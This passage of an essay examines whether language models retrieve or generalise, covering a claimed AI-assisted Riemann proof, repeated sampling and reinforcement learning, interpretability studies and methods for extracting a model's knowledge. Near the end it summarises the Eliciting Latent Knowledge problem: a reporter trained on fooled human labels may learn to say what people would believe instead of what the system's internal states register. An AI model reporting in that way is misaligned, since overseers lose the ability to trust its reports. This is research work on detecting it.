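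Lean can't show how much of the proof came from Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. This account all comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, and an outsider would find it hard to check.

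In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a different result about the zeta function, which the company's mathematicians examined and related to earlier work. By November there was a full proof. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but so may a stronger model or more attempts.

The hypothesis was among the best-documented open problems in mathematics. Months before Alpöge's announcement, however, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians. The draft became public within hours of the announcement, and Datta reports that Masullo considered it incomplete. There is no sign that Claude's proof drew on it, but a model could in principle train on a circulating draft that most of the field has never seen, so caution is warranted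 with any open problem.

### Are the ideas new?

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said the Riemann hypothesis was so prized because he thought a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Only a new type of mathematics would clearly go beyond recombining existing ideas.

Keating's first impression was that the November proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, but those ingredients may not have been new to mathematics. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to early reviewers, a core idea is to carry methods from the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers. The Weil conjectures include a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, and mathematicians finished proving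 them in the 1970s. Many people had already hoped to transfer those methods, so if the reviewers are right, the new part was finding a way to do it.

James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the proof builds conceptual theory and how much applies existing techniques. His caution seems right. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, points out that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what the proof is.

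In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach with the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He argues that every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments, and that a model trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than a person can. To test this idea, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29 per cent).

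The map was made automatically from the names of files and the results inside them. Alpöge concedes that the Lean code it describes is full of "garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Datta reports that one team has cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. If that holds up, some of the breadth Zador measured may come from material the proof did not need.

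The comparison with Deep Blue also leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing which steps to try. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. Blind search would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, which no computer could do. A model that picks a good move 95 per cent of the time would complete the whole proof about once in 170 attempts. Search may well have been essential, but it could work only because the model had learned in training to choose good moves.

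### An enzyme and an earlier research group

Outside mathematics, it can be even harder to establish who made a discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

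Anyone could settle the matter of the October 2025 Erdős problems by reading the published papers, but findings that a user shares with a chatbot leave no public record, so even a perfect search of the literature and the training corpus would miss them. The company would also have to examine what people had typed into the model. The Copenhagen group's account doesn't prove that Claude reused the group's work, but while that possibility remains, the enzyme is poor evidence that a model can make discoveries in biology.

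### Many attempts and a strict checker

Models can solve problems that they almost always get wrong, provided that something picks out the rare success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this comes to 63 per cent. A person who asked such a model once would conclude that it could not do the problem, even though checking 1,000 attempts would probably turn up a solution.

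Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this effect in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a set of real programming problems, one open model solved 15.9 per cent with a single attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one passing solution to 56 per cent. Where no automatic check existed, the researchers tried other ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, but these stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The model was still producing more correct answers, but there was no reliable way to identify them. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where Lean can check proofs automatically, and why the same method is much slower in biology, where a check may take weeks in a laboratory.

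Most of the information in a long proof must come from the model rather than the checker. A checker that picks one answer out of 1,000 supplies only about 10 bits, less than a single random token carried in the capacity experiments described earlier, and a long proof contains far more than that.

A model needs far fewer attempts to find a proof if it can check each step separately. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. If it can check only complete proofs, it will need about ten billion attempts at the whole proof on average, but if it can check each step before going on, it will need only about 100 attempts at single steps, ten for each. Lean can check partial work in this way, so a model may make many logical errors before it produces a valid proof. The finished proof is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons reliably.

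### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same formula underlies a dispute over whether reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing an automatic check teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or makes it more likely to use methods it already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

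For example, suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90 per cent and cuts the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But given 1,000 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one can still solve only the first. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models were already reasonably likely to produce most of the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

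In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues object that when the original models have hundreds of attempts at a contest problem, they often reach the right answer by luck, through wrong reasoning. When Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, which adds some error. Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most of them, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

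The training may also have been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics tests, the researchers saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives the cleanest evidence for new abilities. The researchers first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two operations. Fine-tuning on correct worked examples of the same problems did not have this effect. The small models in the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues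 had failed at much the same task, so their failure may have been due as much to their training as to limits on what such models can learn.

Yue's result is about which stage of training an ability comes from, though it is sometimes taken as support for the view that models only retrieve. A model that has had no reinforcement learning but solves an unfamiliar problem by valid reasoning has generalised, even if it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. The tests used fairly small open models and problems with known answers, so they can't show what much longer training contributed to the proofs of 2026.

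### Which grades of novelty the results establish

GPT-5's ten Erdős problems are not evidence of any of the higher grades of novelty, because the solutions were already in print. The unit-distance counterexample and the Riemann proof rule out copying or paraphrasing a known solution about as firmly as any evidence could. Both are at least recombination, of a kind that a nearest-neighbour generator could not produce. Averaging passages on number theory and geometry produces a text about both subjects, but a proof needs each technique to work on objects nobody had applied it to before.

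That also requires applying rules. But Lean accepts only valid steps, so a finished proof doesn't show that the model usually gets such steps right. Better evidence of rule application is that the model produced valid steps often enough for a search of practical size to find a whole proof.

None of the cases yet shows that a model has invented a new concept, as the first people to use negative numbers did. Maynard's question about theory-building concerns this kind of invention, which lies beyond the four grades set out at the start. Quasi-Riemann seems not to involve a new concept, on Keating's reading. The Riemann proof might, but nobody will know until mathematicians can explain how it works.

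## Mechanisms found inside models

A correct answer doesn't show how it was produced, even if nobody had solved the problem before. Suppose one program adds numbers below 100 by looking up the sum in a table of 10,000 answers, and another adds the digits and carries. Both programs give the same answers for those numbers, so you have to read their code to tell them apart. A language model's weights are much harder to read than code, so researchers have to work out what a part of the model computes and then check their explanation by changing that part.

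Today's chatbots run on transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a particular text are the layer's activations. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. For each token, the attention part assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in those proportions. The feed-forward part then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. A "circuit" is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

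### Feed-forward layers as memories

If a model stores text, the feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look, because they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their arithmetic resembles a lookup table:

output = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, each kᵢ is a "key" and each vᵢ is the "value" that goes with it. The layer adds each value to its output in proportion to how strongly x matches the corresponding key. The nearest-neighbour generator described at the start works in much the same way, with stored contexts as keys and the tokens that followed them as values, except that its shares must add up to 1.

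To find out what the keys matched, the researchers studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer, trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", one in the thirteenth matched text that stopped partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to", and one in the last matched passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, and those in the upper layers responded more often to subject matter.

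The keys therefore seem to hold patterns that many passages share, rather than the passages themselves. The model also combines many keys at once, with between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's keys active on new text. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. By contrast, every token the nearest-neighbour generator writes must have followed at least one of its neighbours. When the layer's top token did match that of a single value, it was often a very common word such as "the", or the text was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single key-value pairs and combine many pairs to make its other predictions.

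However, describing a feed-forward layer as a "memory" is little evidence on its own that the model retrieves rather than generalises. Any feed-forward layer of this design can be written as keys and values, whatever it computes. Similarly, Domingos's formula fits both a network that has learned a rule and one that has copied its training set.

### Copying from the prompt

Attention can perform a more literal kind of lookup. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a type of head that finds an earlier match in the prompt and copies what came next.

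Suppose that a prompt mentions an invented person called Velm Tarrow and later repeats "Velm", and that each name is a single token. A head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list, so the list for "Tarrow" records that "Velm" came just before it. At the second "Velm", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token whose list records "Velm" as the preceding token. It finds "Tarrow" and raises the probability that "Tarrow" comes next.

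This is nearest-neighbour retrieval in almost exactly the sense defined earlier. The stored contexts are places in the prompt, and each place's attention share counts towards the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues also describe a looser "nearest neighbor" version, in which the earlier token only has to be similar to the current one. The head searches the prompt, not the training corpus, so it works even if "Velm Tarrow" has never appeared anywhere else. The researchers identify these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head is therefore an example of both retrieval and generalisation, because it looks up entries in the prompt using a general procedure learned in training.

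The evidence that models depend on induction heads is strongest for small models. Across 34 models, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

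*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled all the induction heads in three somewhat larger models while they predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Nobody has shown as directly that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability in the leading models.

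### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest example of a learned rule comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

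The network soon got every training sum right but failed on most unseen sums, as it would if it had stored the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a rotation. Imagine a circle with 113 equally spaced positions. Going 50 steps round it and then another 80 takes you once round the circle and 17 steps further. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

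cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The number w sets the size of a step. The network uses five sizes, 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. With the first, 50 steps make six full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, and 80 steps make nine full turns plus 103/113. The two fractions add up to one full turn plus 12/113. Seventeen steps end at the same point, because 17 × 14 = 238, and 238/113 of a turn is two full turns plus 12/113.

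The network then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the five values of w

The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. With only the first step size, the right answer, 17, would score 1 and 25 would score 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. If the scores from all five step sizes are added with equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4.

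Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five step sizes from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer with formulas made from sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3 per cent, and accuracy did not change. This layer has the key–value form that Geva and colleagues described, but here it helps to carry out a rule.

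The network began to learn the rule long before its answers showed it. For about the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, but its loss on unseen sums barely changed. Anyone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the rule was already in its weights. The loss fell suddenly only when the network began to lose its memorised answers. A penalty on large weights seems to have driven the change, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than a store of answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the network never generalised to unseen sums. With enough training data, there was no delay.

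Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. Researchers can also miss a rule by looking for it in the wrong form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that learned to multiply with remainders turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. After division by 7, for instance, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4, so 2 × 4 can be worked out by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1. These networks had seemed to use a messier method until the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, which made the method simple to describe.

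### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the addition network, researchers could work out nearly the whole computation. In larger models, they more often test whether the activations contain a particular piece of information by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that information from the activations.

The best-known case uses the board game Othello. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a model on such lists without showing it a board or the rules. The model had 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that it predicts a legal move in 99.94 per cent of positions. *Mechanistic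 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model still made legal moves when the researchers removed every game that began with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from its training data.

The researchers recorded the model's activations during games and trained probes to predict from them whether each square was black, white or empty. The more flexible probes were right 88 to 98 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were right 76 to 79 per cent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this raised the doubt that a flexible probe might be working out the board itself from a record of the moves.

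A later paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed that doubt. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and they recovered the board state. The first linear probes probably failed because converting "mine" to "black" depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that conversion.

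Part of the board is also easy to guess without tracking flips, since an unflipped disc still belongs to whoever placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes with a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. It concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the probe labels discs "mine" and "yours".

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations so that the probe would read a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves had not changed. A model that chose its moves by matching the list to similar games would not be expected to change its predictions.

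*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. The model that predicted planetary orbits may have failed to learn forces because it could predict positions well without them, whereas keeping track of flipped discs helps with almost every move in Othello.

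### Tracing steps in a commercial model

Othello researchers knew in advance what to look for. In a commercial chatbot nobody has a list of everything its activations might represent, and single neurons are a poor guide because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these into features, directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of many possible features, only a few of them active at a time:

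f = max(0, Wx + b)

x′ = Df + c

loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here f holds the feature strengths, and x′ is the list rebuilt from them. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises using too many features at once. Training adjusts W, b, D and c, while λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers then label each feature by reading texts in which it is active.

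*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, used a related tool that imitates the feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding activations. This produces a "replacement model" made of features, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features.

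When the model computed 36 + 59, it used two paths at once. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for a sum of about 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The answer that fits both is 95. The second path depends on what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table, which stores the last digit of the sum for each pair of final digits. This table needs only 100 entries, whereas a table of all the sums of numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model therefore retrieves a small fact that it can use in many sums.

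The same feature was active in texts that never mention addition. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A direct match between the wording of a sum and the wording of a citation would not explain this. If commercial models use a similar method, the approximate path may help explain their mistakes on sums with 20 or more digits, because a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine the middle digits.

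Two-step questions provide another test. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have stored that whole statement, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital. The researchers found features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a stored association and an inference for the same answer.

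Some of the model's features also work across languages. The model used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, French and Chinese paragraphs shared more features with their English translations than in a smaller model. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on training text that shares ideas, rather than words, with the prompt.

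These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. It also doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so a step that appears in it may not exist in Claude. The experiments on the original model are therefore the most important evidence, and the results for Texas and the journal don't depend on the replacement model being right in every detail.

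### Are the features the model's own units?

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained model, so its features may partly reflect its own design. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. About 30 per cent of the features were the same. The same year, Leask and colleagues found that a second autoencoder could split features into smaller ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features for a scientist, Germany and a famous person. These results suggest that the features are not the basic units of a model, because one would expect repeated training to find the same basic units, and they should be harder to split.

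The autoencoder may not be necessary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that people can understand the feed-forward layers' own keys and values almost as well as an autoencoder's features. Those keys and values are part of the model, but that doesn't mean each one represents a separate concept.

This dispute has little effect on the Dallas result. Replacing "Texas" with "California" made the model answer with California's capital, whether "Texas" is one feature, twenty features or a region without sharp boundaries. The choice of units matters much more to anyone who wants to list everything a model has learned or teach people something from it. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy".

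### Separating memorised from general-purpose weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from generalisation without choosing features. They sorted the weights of OLMo 2 7B by how much the model's predictions depended on them across many texts.

Merullo and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, using the same kind of approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used for influence functions. The loss on a single memorised passage can rise very sharply when the weights move in certain directions. But different passages depend on different directions, so the curvature in each of these directions is low when averaged over a large body of text. The average stays higher in directions that many texts use. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised passages to depend on directions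 with low average curvature.

They then removed the low-curvature parts of the feed-forward weights in three of the model's layers. Before the change, the model could recite 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages from its training corpus. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used in choosing the settings, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

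| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

If the model reasoned by reciting stored passages, removing the weights it needed for recitation should have damaged its reasoning too. Accuracy on the rarest kinds of fact, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by as much as 78 per cent, while accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, hardly changed. Common facts presumably help the model predict many texts, so the weights that hold them would have higher curvature.

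An experiment with image classifiers shows more clearly that memorisation and generalisation can coexist. The researchers trained a network on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels, and then edited it in the same way. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled pictures and the correct one for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5 per cent and the correct one for 66.5 per cent. The network had already learned enough to classify most of these pictures correctly, but before the edit it usually gave the memorised label instead.

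The separation in language models is less clean. The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler method, which removed the smallest components of the weights without measuring curvature, suppressed recitation about as well in the 7-billion-parameter model. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised passages, which might return after further training. Curvature also has limits as a test of individual examples. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure could show when a model had started to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training data.

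Arithmetic is the hardest result to interpret. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or a precise method that few other tasks use. Low curvature shows only that most texts don't need a direction, so a low-curvature direction could hold either, and Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 suggests that both could be involved, because it uses a memorised table of final digits as one step in a procedure that works on sums it may never have seen.

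## Getting out what a model knows: questions and readings of its internal states

Asking a model questions takes much less work than tracing a circuit, which is slow and explains one ability at a time. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested whether models could fill the gap in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" without looking anything up. A knowledge base is a database of statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). If training had put such statements into the weights, people might query a model instead of building the database by hand.

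A fixed list of questions can only uncover facts that the tester thought to ask about. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) raises this objection against benchmarks in general. One way around the problem is to use each answer to generate the next questions.

### A knowledge base built from answers

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4o mini for facts about Vannevar Bush, the engineer who imagined a web of linked documents in 1945, in the form of subject–relation–object triples. They then had the model identify the named entities in its answers, such as MIT, and asked it about each of those, repeating the process to a depth of ten layers. Afterwards they merged duplicates, such as "isA" and "instanceOf" where the model had used both for the same relation.

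The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. The program queried the model on 5.8 million entities and got facts for half of them. The result, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples.

To measure accuracy, Hu and colleagues searched the web for 1,000 of the triples and had another model compare each with the top five results. The results supported 31 per cent and contradicted 7 per cent. Another 1 per cent looked implausible, and the remaining 61 per cent were plausible but unconfirmed. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 31 to 92 per cent, even if the judging model made no mistakes. In runs covering about 20,000 entities each, web results supported 38 per cent of the triples from GPT-4o mini and 78 per cent of those from the larger GPT-4o. A full run with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $825,000.

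Accuracy fell as the questions moved further from the starting point. Among fictional characters, the model produced "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and "Agent 71" followed by "Agent 72". It seems to have learned the pattern of such names and continued the series where it had no facts. This is a kind of generalisation, but it fills a database with false entries.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked about Bush 100 times, 52 runs gave about 21 triples each and 32 gave about 38. Of 318,000 statements that one person was married to another, only 8,000 had a matching statement with the spouses reversed, which is consistent with the reversal curse. The river Elbe appeared under several names and with two lengths.

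The paper gives two estimates of the share of GPTKB's entities that were missing from Wikidata, 63 and 69.5 per cent. These entries would be the main reason to use GPTKB, but they are also the hardest to check.

A later version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), switched to GPT-4.1 and extracted 100 million triples from it for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) merges duplicates during the questioning and contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

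### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Even 100 million answers give only a lower bound on what a model has stored. As *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out, the original GPTKB came from a single run, in English, from one starting entity. It also covers only what fits into a triple, so it omits grammar and procedures. If GPT-4o mini has about 8 billion parameters, an estimate from outside OpenAI, Hu and colleagues recovered one triple for every 79 parameters. They calculate from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on storage that 4 parameters per triple could be enough. Everything else stored in the weights must account for much of the difference, but some of it may be facts that the questions did not reach.

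Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much a model can hold without expressing it. They first needed a definition of knowing a fact that did not depend on a single answer. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score computed from the model. Then

K = pairs with the correct answer scored higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

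K depends on how answers are scored. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations, and here it came from a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

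One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

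Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities of writing each answer put three pairs in the right order, so K is 0.375, while the probe ordered all eight correctly. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses".

The full study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat every external score for every model and type of question, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of "True", so people can extract more knowledge from these models by proposing answers for them to check than by asking for the answer.

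In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. Some of these cases must be luck, because a random ranking of one correct and four wrong answers puts the correct one first a fifth of the time. But the probe had learned to do more than recognise the answers the model was most likely to give. Its correct training examples were the model's first-choice answers, so a probe that had learned only to recognise those would have ranked an answer the model never writes near the bottom.

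Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave the right answer to 21.2 per cent of the questions, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent. The figure rose to 32.0 per cent when the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing. The probe could therefore pick out some correct answers that were missing from the model's 1,000 samples, but only after the researchers had supplied them.

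### When nobody can supply the labels

Gekhman and colleagues could train their probe because Wikidata contained the right answers. For questions that nobody can answer, there are no labels to train on. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it shows the diamond still in place. The system's internal states may register the theft even though the picture looks normal. Suppose someone trains a second program, the "reporter", to read those states and answer whether the diamond is there, using cases that people have labelled. The reporter might learn to give the answer contained in the internal states, or to predict what a person looking at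 the picture would believe. These two methods give different answers only when people are fooled, and in those cases the labels are wrong too, so adding more labels of the same kind doesn't favour the first method. The problem could be especially bad for language models, because much of what their training text records is what people believe.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted the average for each ending, so that a probe could not just read off which word came last. They then trained a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

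[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Outputs of 0.5 for everything would also make this term small, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The loss uses no labels, and swapping true and false throughout leaves it unchanged, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

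Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt pushed a model towards wrong answers, which suggests it was detecting something other than what the model was about to output.

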